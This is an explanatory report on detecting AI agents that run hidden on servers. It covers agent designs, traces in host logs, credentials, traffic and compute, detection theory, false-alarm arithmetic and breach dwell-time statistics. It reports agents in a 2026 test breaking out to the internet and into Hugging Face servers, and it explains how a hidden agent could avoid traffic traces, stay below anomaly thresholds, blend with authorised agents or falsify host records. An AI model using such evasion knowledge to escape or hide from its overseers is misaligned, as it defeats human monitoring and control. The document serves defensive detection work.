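# Detecting an AI agent that conceals itself on computer servers

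## What a hidden agent is and what traces it leaves

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line, that takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Organisations use agents to write software, process documents and answer customers, and they generally know which ones they have started. A hidden agent runs on servers without authorisation and escapes notice, either because something conceals its activity or because that activity looks like normal work. Finding one is a computer security problem, and most of the methods come from the search for human intruders. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents in an internal test of hacking ability reached the internet and broke into servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

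*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop in which the agent plans its next move, acts through the available tools, observes the result and repeats. The model does the planning, and surrounding software, which the paper calls the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back. This division matters for detection because each turn of the loop involves a model call and an action on a machine, which can leave records in different places.

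*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a detector for agents that employees run on office computers without permission. It similarly defines an agent as software that reaches a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools of its own. A commercial coding assistant fits this definition, and so does a script of a few dozen lines, which a search for known products would miss.

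### Servers, processes and logs

A server is a computer that provides a service to other computers over a network, usually around the clock and with nobody sitting at it. Each program running on it is a process, and processes start other processes, so one can trace which process started which. A container is an isolated environment in which processes run as if nothing else were running on the machine. Operators create containers and delete them within seconds. A cluster is a group of servers that its owner manages as one, with a program called a scheduler assigning jobs to the machines.

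A credential, such as a password, digital key or temporary token, proves to a system that its holder is allowed to use the system. Many credentials belong to programs rather than people. A log is a time-stamped list of events recorded by a machine or service as it runs, and telemetry is the general term for records that machines, networks and cloud services produce about their own activity. An intruder that wants to stay also needs persistence, which is a way for its program or access to survive a restart, a shutdown or a password change.

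### Unnoticed and hidden

Dwell time, the time between an intruder's first access and its discovery, can be long even when the intruder doesn't try to hide. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, described such a case among its own security incidents. In March 2026 an attacker stole a key that gave access to publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR says it missed this because its staff were used to enormous evaluations and streams of spurious error messages, and because its dashboard did not show every user the requests that had hit usage limits. The model's developer had also donated the credits, so no bill arrived and no spending cap stopped the usage.

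Canale and Soulis make a similar distinction among office workers. Most people who run an unapproved agent never asked for approval, and they leave its ordinary traces in place. A few hide the agent on purpose. The detector isn't guaranteed to find these agents, because a person with full control of a machine can defeat a detector that runs on it.

If an agent is merely unnoticed, the evidence already exists and a defender has to make sure someone reads it. METR, for example, added spending alerts to its keys where it could and worked to remove alerts that were only noise. But if an agent is deliberately hiding, the records on any machine it controls may be incomplete or false, so a defender should give more weight to records the agent can't reach, held by the network operator or the cloud company.

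### Two designs

The model behind an agent has to run on some computer, and the location of that computer determines much of the evidence.

A remote-model agent consists of a small program on the server and a model running elsewhere, which the program contacts through an API (an interface that lets one program use another). The program needs very little computing power; a consumer laptop with an internet connection is enough, according to *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026). But it must stay in contact with the model, because every step of reasoning requires another request. A cybersecurity director interviewed for the paper called monitoring traffic to the model providers' addresses "the single most reliable detection strategy available today."

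That is one practitioner's judgement, not a measured detection rate. Bollinger and colleagues add that ordinary developers now generate so much of the same traffic that volume alone proves little. The address can also mislead. Canale and Soulis list aggregators, which resell many companies' models, and relays, which pass requests on under their own domain names, so a list of well-known providers identifies only requests sent to those providers directly. The cost doesn't stand out either. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a highly active agent might produce 5 million tokens (fragments of words) a day, for about $75.

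A self-hosted agent runs its own model. It needs the weights, which are the file of learned numbers that makes up the model, and accelerators, the specialised chips (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) that run large models at a useful speed. The same director put the minimum for a frontier-capable system at eight to sixteen GPUs, and at seventy-two or more for some architectures. The agent's reasoning need not produce any outside traffic, because a model on the same machine answers over an internal connection.

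*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) demonstrates this design with a self-spreading program that ran entirely on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The experimenters deliberately gave it no provider's key and no cloud computing, so it depended on accelerators inside the networks it entered. An agent built on a company's unreleased model would first have to copy out or recreate its weights, and might then need specialised infrastructure and far more hardware, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). According to the paper, these barriers are not fixed, because smaller open-weight models are improving quickly.

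An agent can combine these designs. For example, a self-hosted worm could collect provider keys as it spreads and use them. Inside an AI company, a remote-model agent may call the company's own model service, in which case its requests never cross the outer boundary, where most traffic monitoring takes place.

### Four families of trace

**Host activity** is what happens on the machine itself, such as processes starting, files changing and connections opening. Canale and Soulis, for example, treat a process as a probable agent if it connects to a model service and has a command shell among its descendants. Analysts can join many such events into a provenance graph, which uses system logs to map which process created, read or changed which file, process or connection. Some host evidence remains after the process ends, such as installed software, configuration files and the operating system's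 record of past programs. A home-made agent leaves less of this evidence. Canale and Soulis classify an agent that is not a packaged product as visible only while it runs, on the network and in its configuration.

Agents also do much the same things as developers' ordinary tools, and Canale and Soulis argue that behaviour alone can't always distinguish them. They call two programs "behavioural twins" if both start the same processes and make the same number of connections at the same times, but the programs or the services they contact have different names. A detector that depends only on behaviour must give the same result for both twins. If one is an agent and the other is the same script connected to an index of software packages instead of a model, the detector will either miss the agent or flag the harmless script.

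Canale and Soulis call the result trivial and concede that real agents may differ from real scripts in finer ways, such as the rhythm of a model's reply or how closely a command follows it. Still, the argument explains why agents are hard to catch with anomaly detection, which flags activity that departs from a learned or declared model of normal behaviour. Settings strict enough to catch the agent tend to raise the false alarm rate, the share of harmless events that a detector flags. Describing years of attempts to flag odd server behaviour automatically, a security engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that "we never really succeeded at that." Canale and Soulis propose combining behaviour with the name of the remote service, which helps less when somebody has disguised the name.

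**The use of identities and credentials** leaves a separate trace, because many systems log who signed in, from where, and what they requested. Suppose a backup program's credential is used to list the permissions of other accounts. The password is correct and nothing has broken, but the request is suspicious because a backup program has no reason to make it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends monitoring for machine identities "behaving like a very fast, very tireless human."

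**Outbound traffic**, or egress, is traffic that leaves a machine or network. A simple example of a possible trace in this traffic is a database server looking up the address of an AI provider when no application on the server uses AI. When looking for human intruders, defenders search outbound traffic for command and control, the channel through which an intruder sends instructions to a compromised machine and receives results. A remote-model agent's calls to its model serve a similar purpose. A self-hosted agent may have no equivalent channel, and Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expect malware that operates with little or no command and control.

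**The computing power an agent uses** shows up in processor time, memory, electricity and money. If a rack of accelerators draws full power when the scheduler lists no job, an unscheduled job is running. Compute accounting is a routine form of this check, which compares the processor time, memory, power and cost of what ran with the authorised jobs. METR's missing $600,000 was a trace of this kind, though it accumulated on an account with a model provider and not on METR's own machines.

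| Family of trace | Remote-model agent | Self-hosted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Host activity | A small program and the commands it starts | The same, plus a very large file and a process that runs the model |
| Identities and credentials | Usually a key or account with a model provider, besides any local credentials | Local credentials only |
| Outbound traffic | A request for every step of reasoning | None for reasoning; a large transfer when the weights arrive |
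| Computing power | Little on the server; the charge falls on somebody's account | Busy accelerators whenever the model is working |

### Three places and their record-keepers

Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* distinguishes a rogue internal deployment, in which a model runs without permission inside its developer's datacentre, from a rogue external deployment, in which the model's weights have left the datacentre and run on hardware the developer does not control. For detection, it helps to divide external deployments into those on rented cloud machines and those on third-party servers, because different people hold the records for each.

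In the developer's own cluster, one organisation holds nearly all the relevant records: the scheduler's job list, the host logs, the sign-in records, the network data and often the model's own inputs and outputs. The main task is to combine them. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), which presents a monitoring system for agents on scientific clusters, argues that checking an agent's identity is not enough, since a properly identified agent can still abuse its authority. In the paper's experiments, the system detected a coordinated attack only when it correlated behaviour across several agents.

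When an agent runs on a rented cloud machine, the cloud company has the billing and account records and can observe traffic entering and leaving the machine, while the customer has whatever logs exist inside it. If someone rented the machine with a stolen credential, no honest customer is reading the logs inside it, and the bill goes to someone who didn't rent it. A model provider may also have records of requests to the model, although Bollinger and colleagues note that some providers let business customers turn this logging off.

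The owner of a third-party server can have thorough records of what happened on it without being able to observe the model responsible. Hugging Face reconstructed an intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events, but when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it still did not know which model had carried it out. Mittelsteadt and colleagues conclude that no single observer is enough, because model and cloud providers can observe activity where a request enters their service, while network operators are best placed to detect what follows on their own machines. The agents of July 2026 left traces on the systems of all three, since they also ran code in a customer's container on Modal, a cloud computing company.

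### Agents and human intruders

The nearest human counterpart to a hidden agent is the advanced persistent threat, a skilled, well-resourced intruder, often working for a state, who aims to stay in a network for a long time. One software engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that looking for technical differences between agents and people would be "futile", and advised defenders to treat agents as human actors and monitor them the same way. This advice seems right for credentials. The SANS Internet Storm Center observes that once the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion could run code there, they relied mainly on exposed service credentials. The remedies it recommends, narrow permissions and short-lived credentials, long predate AI agents.

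Mittelsteadt and colleagues write that human groups can take months to prepare an operation against a well-defended target and months more to maintain a foothold, and they expect agents to shorten both. A fast agent produces many events in a short time, which should make it easier to notice, but it also leaves defenders less time to react. An agent can also work slowly, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect some to stay below the thresholds at which anomaly detectors respond.

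People can manage only so many intrusions at once, but copies of an agent can work in parallel on many targets or many parts of one. Hugging Face described thousands of actions spread over many short-lived containers and similar environments. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) points out that when activity is spread out this way, any one machine can hold evidence of only part of it, and that nobody has yet established which kind of monitoring would detect it or how many false alarms that monitoring would raise.

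Round-the-clock activity is weak evidence of a hidden agent. An agent needs no sleep, but automated backups also run outside human working hours. Bollinger and colleagues rate non-human pacing as a low-value signal because it is easy to mimic. Unlike human intruders, hidden agents may also blend in with the authorised agents that organisations now deploy for IT administration. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect malicious agents to do this by using the same tools and interfaces.

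An AI agent needs computing power to plan each step of an intrusion, whereas a person can plan one without using anyone's accelerators. The agent's computation must run on the server it has entered, on other captured hardware or at a model provider. The owner of the hardware it uses has a record of that use, even when the owner of the server does not.

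## Theory: what no detector can guarantee

To find a hidden agent, a defender must distinguish its traces from those of ordinary work. No detector can do this correctly for every program. When intrusions are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms.

### Why no program can classify every program

In November 1983 Fred Cohen wrote an experimental computer virus for a weekly security seminar. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, then argued that no program can correctly sort all programs into viruses and non-viruses, and repeated the argument in *Computer Viruses* (1987). By Cohen's definition, a virus is a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. The proof is by contradiction:

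1. Suppose a program D exists that reads any other program, always finishes, and answers correctly whether that program is a virus.
2. Because D is an ordinary program, somebody can build it into another one, called C. C runs D on C's own code and then does the opposite of what D's answer implies.
3. If D answers "virus", C infects nothing. C is therefore not a virus, and D is wrong.
4. If D answers "not a virus", C infects other programs. C is therefore a virus, and D is wrong again.
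5. D has no other answer to give, so no such program can exist.

Watching a program's behavior instead of reading its code doesn't avoid the problem. Programmers often use a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run) to compile a new version of the same compiler, and by Cohen's definition this is an infection, which only particular inputs trigger. To separate harmless infections from malicious ones, a detector would have to judge those inputs by their appearance, which is the original problem.

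The result does not depend on the details of viruses either. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, derives it from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can answer this question in every case. If an infection is added as the last step of any harmless program, the new program infects something only if the harmless part finishes, so a perfect virus detector would also solve the halting problem. The same argument works if the last step is starting an unauthorised agent.

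Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, applies this reasoning to programs written by AI agents and finds that a finite record of a program's behaviour can confirm that it has done something forbidden, but not that it never will. One of the paper's examples is a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and does the forbidden thing only if it finds one. Certifying that program as safe would require proving Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that no such number exists.

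### What the proof leaves open

The proof rules out a detector that is always right, but not one that is usually right. Cohen suggested accepting some missed viruses and false alarms in order to catch many viruses. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that when no algorithm can decide whether an output breaks a rule, every automatic filter on a model that can produce any text will misjudge infinitely many outputs. The paper also notes that this sets no minimum average error, because the misjudged outputs may hardly ever occur.

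Pérez-Acle measured how often the difficulty arises by generating 2.2 million random short programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. A test that ran each program for 128 steps missed none of the unsafe ones whose behaviour could be settled. This result does not cover programs written to defeat a particular test, which include a deliberately hidden agent. To defeat a detector, however, the program C in Cohen's proof has to contain a working copy of it. Cohen also noted that an attacker who knows a detector's threshold can stay within it, and suggested adaptive thresholds that attackers can't easily work out.

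Cohen also held that a suitable detector exists for any particular virus, but Chess and White later showed in *An Undetectable Computer Virus* that there are viruses no algorithm can detect, even under a looser definition of detection. They thought the practical effect would be small.

Restrictions on a system can limit the harm without any detector. Cohen pointed out that a virus can't spread between users if no information passes between them, and that it can't infect a machine whose functions nobody can change. But both restrictions rule out most of what people want from a computer. Other restrictions make detection decidable, meaning that some algorithm always gives the correct answer. If programs may run only for a limited time, a defender can run each one for that long in a closed environment and observe the result. Pérez-Acle proves that, in the worst case, a checker that is always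 right can't be much faster than this. Detection is also decidable in principle on any real computer, because its memory is finite, but even 16 kilobytes of memory has 2^131,072 possible states, far too many to examine.

Some systems in daily use give up completeness instead. The eBPF verifier, which checks small extension programs before an operating system's core runs them, admits only those it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can also be exact if it observes all of a running program's actions, can stop any of them, and has a definite list of forbidden actions.

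A list of authorised jobs avoids part of the problem of detecting hidden agents. Defenders can look up whether a running process is on the list, and Cohen's proof does not apply to that check. The proof still applies when a listed program does something its owner never intended, or when an agent acts through a listed program.

### Rare intrusions and false alarms

How many errors can a defender accept? Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, answered with Bayes' theorem. Let I mean that an event belongs to an intruder, and A that the detector raises an alert. The person reading the alerts wants to know P(I | A), the probability that an event is the intruder's given that it caused an alert:

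P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

Here P(A | I) is the detection rate, P(A | not I) is the false alarm rate, and P(I) is the base rate, the share of all events that are the intruder's.

Suppose a network produces one million events a day and 20 of them belong to an intruder, a base rate of 0.00002. Axelsson assumed the same rate for a small office with a few dozen workstations. A detector that catches 90% of the intruder's events raises 18 true alerts. If its false alarm rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,980 harmless events. The probability that an alert is real is then 18 divided by 1,018, or just under 1.8%.

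| Detection rate | False alarm rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 20 | 1,000 | 2.0% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| 90% | 0.0018% | 18 | 18 | 50% |

Catching the last two events hardly changes the result, because the detection rate applies to 20 events and the false alarm rate to nearly a million. For an alert to have an even chance of being real, the false alarm rate has to fall to about 0.0018%, or one harmless event in 55,000. Even that may be too high, because studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that most would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms.

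Measurements from a working security team are, if anything, worse than the example. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a study by Yang and colleagues of a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of them were true attacks, or roughly two to thirteen a day. Another 49% correctly matched a rule, but the activity turned out to have a business reason. Making the rule more accurate would not help in those cases, because the analyst needed to know what the organisation had authorised. Security teams often respond by writing exclusions, which stop a rule from alerting on such activity again. A hidden agent whose work fits an exclusion then raises no alert under that rule.

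The same arithmetic applies to detectors built for AI agents. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors of hijacked agents, which are authorised agents that an attacker has redirected by planting instructions in material they read. Given one attacked session and one harmless session, one of their detectors ranked the attacked session as more suspicious about 88% of the time. But if 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts would be real. That 2% is a thousand times the base rate in the worked example. In the published evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, which makes a detector's alerts look far more reliable than they would be in use.

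The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats every event separately. Axelsson acknowledged that an intruder posing as a legitimate user might affect many more records than the example assumes. Suppose the million daily events come evenly from 1,000 machines and the intruder's events all occur on one of them. Each machine then produces about one false alert a day, while the intruder's machine produces about 19 alerts in total. A rule that requires ten alerts from the same machine in a day would almost certainly catch the intruder, and false alerts alone would trigger it about once in 25 years.

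In practice, a single badly configured backup program can produce hundreds of false alarms on one machine, and an intruder can spread its activity over many machines or many weeks. Grouping alerts still gives defenders a way to use signals that are too weak to act on individually. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies based on waiting times to address the same dilemma, that acting on every signal is costly but ignoring signals makes the detector useless.

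### Why a compromised machine cannot vouch for itself

All of these calculations assume that the records are true, but an intruder who controls a machine can falsify what it reports. In the classic demonstration, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984), a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described altering a compiler so that it added a secret password to the program that checks logins. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed the change, so Thompson also made the compiler put the alteration back whenever it compiled a new version of itself. The alteration could then be removed from the source code, and the login program would still have its secret password, with "no trace in source anywhere."

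An inspector who read that source code would have found nothing wrong with it, because the fault was in the tool that turned it into a running program. Similarly, a program that lists a server's running processes gets the list from the operating system, so an intruder who controls the operating system can remove an entry. Installing a second monitoring program on the same server may not help, because it would probably get its information from the same operating system.

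By Bayes' theorem, if a clean machine and a well-disguised compromised one are equally likely to report that nothing is wrong, that report doesn't change the probability of an intrusion. A report that something is wrong can still be informative, since an intruder has little reason to produce one. The argument depends on how much the intruder controls. An agent with an ordinary user's permissions generally can't rewrite the operating system's records, and an agent that gains full control may make mistakes in covering its tracks.

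The defender can get evidence that the intruder can't alter only from a layer the intruder doesn't control. A network switch can record a connection whether or not the server logs it, and a cloud company's bill doesn't depend on the customer's own logs. But these outside records show less. An electricity meter can show that accelerators are busy, but not what they are computing. Garfinkel and Rosenblum (2003), in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*, describe the same trade-off. Detectors on the machine have an excellent view of it but are easy to attack, while detectors on the network are harder to attack but see little of what happens inside the machine. They proposed observing the machine from the software layer beneath it. Another approach is to send logs to a system where the machine can't change them.

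Moving the detector outside still requires trusting the lower layer, which might also be compromised. Thompson warned that such alterations become harder to detect at lower levels, and that one in a processor's built-in instructions would be "almost impossible to detect." To counter the altered compiler, Cohen proposed writing a new compiler and login program too different from the originals for it to recognise. The defender would then depend on the intruder not having prepared for both versions, which is an easier condition to meet than complete trust in either one.

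### What a second detector adds

The same idea lies behind combining detectors. Suppose one detector misses 30% of intrusions and another misses 40%. If their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one says nothing about whether the other will also miss, both will miss 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of intrusions. In general, the share that both miss is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first misses)

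If the second detector misses every intrusion that the first one misses, the last term is 1 and the combined miss rate stays at 30%, so the second detector does not improve detection. At the other extreme, the two detectors could in principle catch every intrusion between them if they never missed the same one. This is possible because their miss rates, 30% and 40%, add up to less than 100%.

Combining detectors also changes the number of false alarms. We can apply these two detectors to the million events in the earlier example, treating their misses as misses of single events and giving each detector a false alarm rate of 0.1%. If the defender investigates every event that either detector flags, there are about 18 true alerts and 2,000 false ones a day. If the defender investigates only events that both flag, and the detectors' errors are independent, there are about eight true alerts and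 one false one a day. Requiring both flags misses more than half of the intruder's events, but it may be the better choice against an intruder who stays long enough to produce many events.

Independence is a strong assumption, and the available evidence suggests that it often fails. Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on one collection of agent sessions and tested them on another. The detectors used different information, including the names of tools, the order of calls and the full text, but none ranked the new sessions better than chance. A separate monitor, trained on neither collection, used a language model to check whether each action served the user's request, and it ranked the new sessions correctly 93% of the time. The study didn't count how often the detectors missed the same sessions, but detectors that all do no better than chance probably can't make up for one another.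 Axelsson reports something similar in an evaluation of signature-matching intrusion detectors for the US defence research agency DARPA, where detection rates fell sharply on previously unknown attacks.

Two detectors can also fail together because they rely on the same records. If an intruder stops a server's log, every detector that depends on it fails, however different their methods. Combining a host log with a cloud bill or a network record is therefore likely to help more than adding another analysis of the host log. An intruder who knows the defences can still look for behaviour that all of them miss, so a low joint miss rate against past intruders may not hold against the next one.

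### Whose single mistake matters

Security professionals often say that a defender must stop every attempt while an intruder needs only one to succeed. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, sets the reverse beside it: the defender needs to detect only one sign of the intruder's presence to begin a response. Both follow from the same formula. If each of *n* independent attempts has a probability *p* of succeeding, the probability that at least one succeeds is

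1 − (1 − p)^n

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 100, this comes to 63%. An intruder who tries 100 ways in, each with a 1% chance of working, will probably get in, and will probably be discovered if it then takes 100 actions that each carry a 1% chance of discovery. A hidden agent already on a server is mostly subject to the second saying, which describes staying on a system, because the first describes breaking in. Bejtlich adds that discovery becomes more likely as an intrusion spreads to more systems.

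Thompson's compiler contained such a mistake, if a second-hand account is right. According to online notes titled *Trusting Trust*, Thompson actually made the alteration inside the organisation, and a small error in the hidden code caused the compiler to grow by one byte each time it compiled itself. Someone in another department noticed the growth, rebuilt the compiler by another route, and removed the alteration without realising it was there.

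The intruder's dilemma holds only under certain conditions. Bejtlich says that detection depends on how much the security team can observe, and the team often doesn't own the machines. Each action's chance of discovery also has to be reasonably independent of the others. If no sensor records a certain kind of action, an intruder can repeat it 10,000 times without adding to the risk of discovery. Finally, someone has to read the alert and understand it. In the worked example, analysts who open 50 of the day's 1,018 alerts at random have about a 60% chance of opening at least one of the 18 real ones, and about a 94% chance over three similar days. These figures assume that analysts recognise a real alert when they see it, which is optimistic when they have just read dozens of false ones.

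In *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), Bejtlich argues that even highly skilled intruders generally can't hide perfectly and perpetually. An intruder who stays for less time and takes less data is harder to detect, but Bejtlich counts both as gains for the defender. This is less reassuring if the intruder is an agent fast enough to finish its work in a short stay.

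## Breach statistics: how long intrusions go unnoticed

If every action an intruder takes carries some risk of discovery, long stays should be rare. Breach investigators have published figures on how long intruders stay hidden for more than a decade, almost all of them about human intruders. The main series is *M-Trends*, a yearly report by Mandiant, a Google-owned company that organisations hire to investigate intrusions. Its best-known figure is the median dwell time, which is the median length of time that intruders in that year's cases stayed hidden.

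### Mandiant's yearly figures

In Mandiant's 2011 cases, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 416 days. Only 6% of the victims discovered the intrusion themselves, and the rest learned of it from outsiders. The intruders used valid credentials in every case. Only 54% of the compromised machines contained malware, so a search for malware would have missed nearly half of them.

The median intrusion in 2025 went unnoticed for 14 days, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). That year, 52% of victims found the first evidence themselves, 34% heard from outsiders such as police forces and security companies, and 14% heard from the intruders. Most of the figures for the years between come from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025).

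| Year of the investigations | Median dwell time (days) | Victims who found the intruder themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | 6% |
| 2012 | 243 | 37% |
| 2014 | 205 | 31% |
| 2016 | 99 | 53% |
| 2018 | 78 | 59% |
| 2020 | 24 | 59% |
| 2022 | 16 | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | 52% |

Very long intrusions have become rarer. In 2018, 19% of intrusions had gone unnoticed for more than a year. In 2024 the share was 7.5%, and another 5.9% had gone unnoticed for between six months and a year. SecurityWeek reported that the longest intrusion Mandiant found in 2013 had lasted six years and three months.

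Mandiant gives the size of its 2025 sample as more than 500,000 hours of investigation, so readers can't tell how many intrusions each percentage is based on. The victims are organisations that learned of an intrusion and then paid for help, so they are not a random sample of organisations, or even of breached ones. Mandiant also has a commercial interest in how serious the problem looks.

The mean dwell time would be much higher than the median, because a few very long cases can greatly raise a mean. If defenders find nine intruders after 10 days and the tenth after 1,000, the median is 10 days and the mean is 109. The median in Mandiant's 2024 cases was 11 days, but the stays of more than a year would alone put the mean above 27 days.

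### Why the median fell

Some of the fall in dwell time shown in the table is due to ransomware rather than better detection. A criminal who encrypts an organisation's files and demands a ransom has to tell the victim, and the dwell time ends with the ransom note. According to Mandiant, the median in 2024 was five days when the intruder notified the victim, 10 days when the victim discovered the intrusion and 26 days when an outsider did. Intruders announced themselves in 49% of ransomware cases and in 5% of the others. When victims of ransomware groups found the intruder themselves, the median was 29 days, so many of the short stays ended because the intruder announced the attack.

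Between 2020 and 2022, the median time an intrusion went unnoticed fell from 24 days to 16, even though the share of victims who found the intruder themselves also fell, from 59% to 37%.

But ransomware can't explain most of the decline. It accounted for 21% of Mandiant's cases in 2024. Without those cases, the share of intrusions discovered within a week drops only from 45.1% to 42.2%, and the median is still between 8 and 30 days, far below the 78 days of 2018. The median for intrusions that victims found themselves, which ransom notes don't affect directly, fell from 56 days in 2015 to 10 in 2024. Better detection is one plausible reason. Another is that more intruders were criminals in a hurry, who are easier to notice. In a further 11% of cases in 2024, intruders stole data for ransom without encrypting it. Mandiant's figures don't separate these causes.

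The mix of intruders also depends on who collects the cases. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) pools data from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, investigators and insurance brokers, and covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. Ransomware was involved in 48% of them, up from 44% a year earlier and more than twice its share of Mandiant's 2024 cases. The mix varies by industry too: espionage was a motive in 2% of healthcare breaches and 15% of manufacturing breaches, so a median detection time for hospitals would mostly reflect attacks by extortionists. Verizon also says incident details are often missing, partly because victims keep them secret.

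The median can also rise because the mix of intruders changes. Espionage groups made up 8% of the intruders Mandiant tracked in its 2024 cases and 16% in 2025, while financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. The overall median dwell time rose from 11 days to 14, even though victims found a larger share of intruders themselves. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to espionage and to North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. Both categories had a median dwell time of 122 days.

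The North Korean workers are a useful comparison for a hidden agent that acts through an authorised account, because the employer issues their credentials and most of their activity is ordinary work. In its 2024 cases, Mandiant found that they had mainly done the jobs they were hired for, though they often gained the power to change code and administer systems.

### What a low median leaves out

A simple model shows how little the median reveals about the best-hidden intruders. Treat each day as one more independent attempt to find the intruder, with the same probability *p* of success. The probability that the intruder is still hidden after *n* days is

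(1 − p)^n

and the median dwell time is the *n* at which this equals one half:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p)

| Daily chance of discovery | Median dwell time | Still hidden after 90 days | Still hidden after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 days | 1% | Practically none |
| 1% | 69 days | 40% | 2.6% |
| 0.1% | 693 days | 91% | 69% |

A 5% daily chance of discovery gives almost exactly Mandiant's median for 2025, but no single daily chance fits all the cases, because too many intrusions last more than a year. For 2024, a constant chance that produced the reported median of 11 days would leave about one intrusion in ten billion undiscovered after a year, whereas 7.5% of Mandiant's cases had lasted longer than that. Some intruders must be much harder to find than others, or become harder to find once they have survived the first weeks.

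Suppose that 100 intrusions begin on the same day. Ninety are noisy, with a 5% chance of being discovered each day, and ten are stealthy, with a 0.1% chance. After a year, defenders have found all 90 noisy intrusions and about three of the stealthy ones. The median dwell time of these 93 known cases is about 14 days. Stealthy intrusions make up 10% of the total, about 3% of the known cases and all of those still hidden. If the stealthy intrusions had been impossible to find, the median would have been 13.5 days, so better concealment would have made the statistics look slightly better.

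A yearly report is less distorted than this example because it also includes old intrusions discovered during the year, such as the one found in 2013 after more than six years. But it can't include intrusions that nobody ever discovers. The daily chance of discovery also varies in practice. For example, a public warning about one group's tools can lead many victims to search for them in the same week.

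An intruder who finishes and leaves may also never appear in breach statistics. If the chance of discovery is 0.1% per day, an intruder who stays for ten days has only about a 1% chance of being discovered during the stay. Intruders can achieve a lot in much less than a day. Criminal groups often pass access to other groups, and Mandiant found that the median time between the first group's entry and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

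### Lost start dates

Even for discovered intrusions, the dwell time is accurate only if the start date is. Investigators count from the earliest evidence of malicious activity they can find, and older evidence may have been deleted. If an intruder has been present for 400 days, the victim keeps logs for 90, and nothing else on the machines shows earlier activity, the measured dwell time will be at most 90 days, less than a quarter of the true figure.

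Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a program that gives espionage groups continuing access to network equipment, lasted 393 days on average in Mandiant's cases. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) warns that victims of such intrusions who keep 90 days of logs can't see how the intruder got in or how far it went. Much of the affected equipment can't run the usual security software and has little storage, so it often holds little evidence to make up for the missing logs. Some intruders also delete logs or change the dates on files.

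Mandiant could not establish how the intruder had entered in 34% of its 2024 cases. Investigators usually need the same early records to work out the route and the date of entry, though they can sometimes find the date without the route. Missing records usually make a stay look shorter than it was, and the error is greatest for the longest stays. Mandiant recommends sending logs at once to central, long-term storage and raising an alert when a machine unexpectedly stops sending them.

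### Tests with a known start

Red-team exercises, in which testers imitate an intruder with permission, avoid both problems because the testers know when they got in and whether anyone found them. In 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran one at a large federal agency without warning its security staff. CISA (2024) calls this type of assessment SILENTSHIELD. The exercise lasted about eight months, and the testers worked openly with the defenders for the last three.

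The testers gained full control of the agency's Windows network and a separate group of servers, then moved from there into outside organisations that the agency's network trusted. After five months, they told the agency's security operations centre, the team that monitors for intrusions, what they had been doing. The agency had not asked whether any suspicious activity was part of a test and did not appear to be investigating.

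Yet the agency had plenty of evidence of the intrusion. Its security software had caught and quarantined several of the testers' tools, including the one that first got them into the Windows network, but staff did not always review the alerts in their daily work. System administrators spent weeks looking into odd network behaviour and never told the security operations centre. The agency's forensic analysts wrote a report on the first break-in that covered only the vulnerable servers, not how far an intruder could have spread. CISA says the defenders failed to detect the testers in these five months. That is true of the organisation as a whole, but several people in it had seen part of the intrusion.

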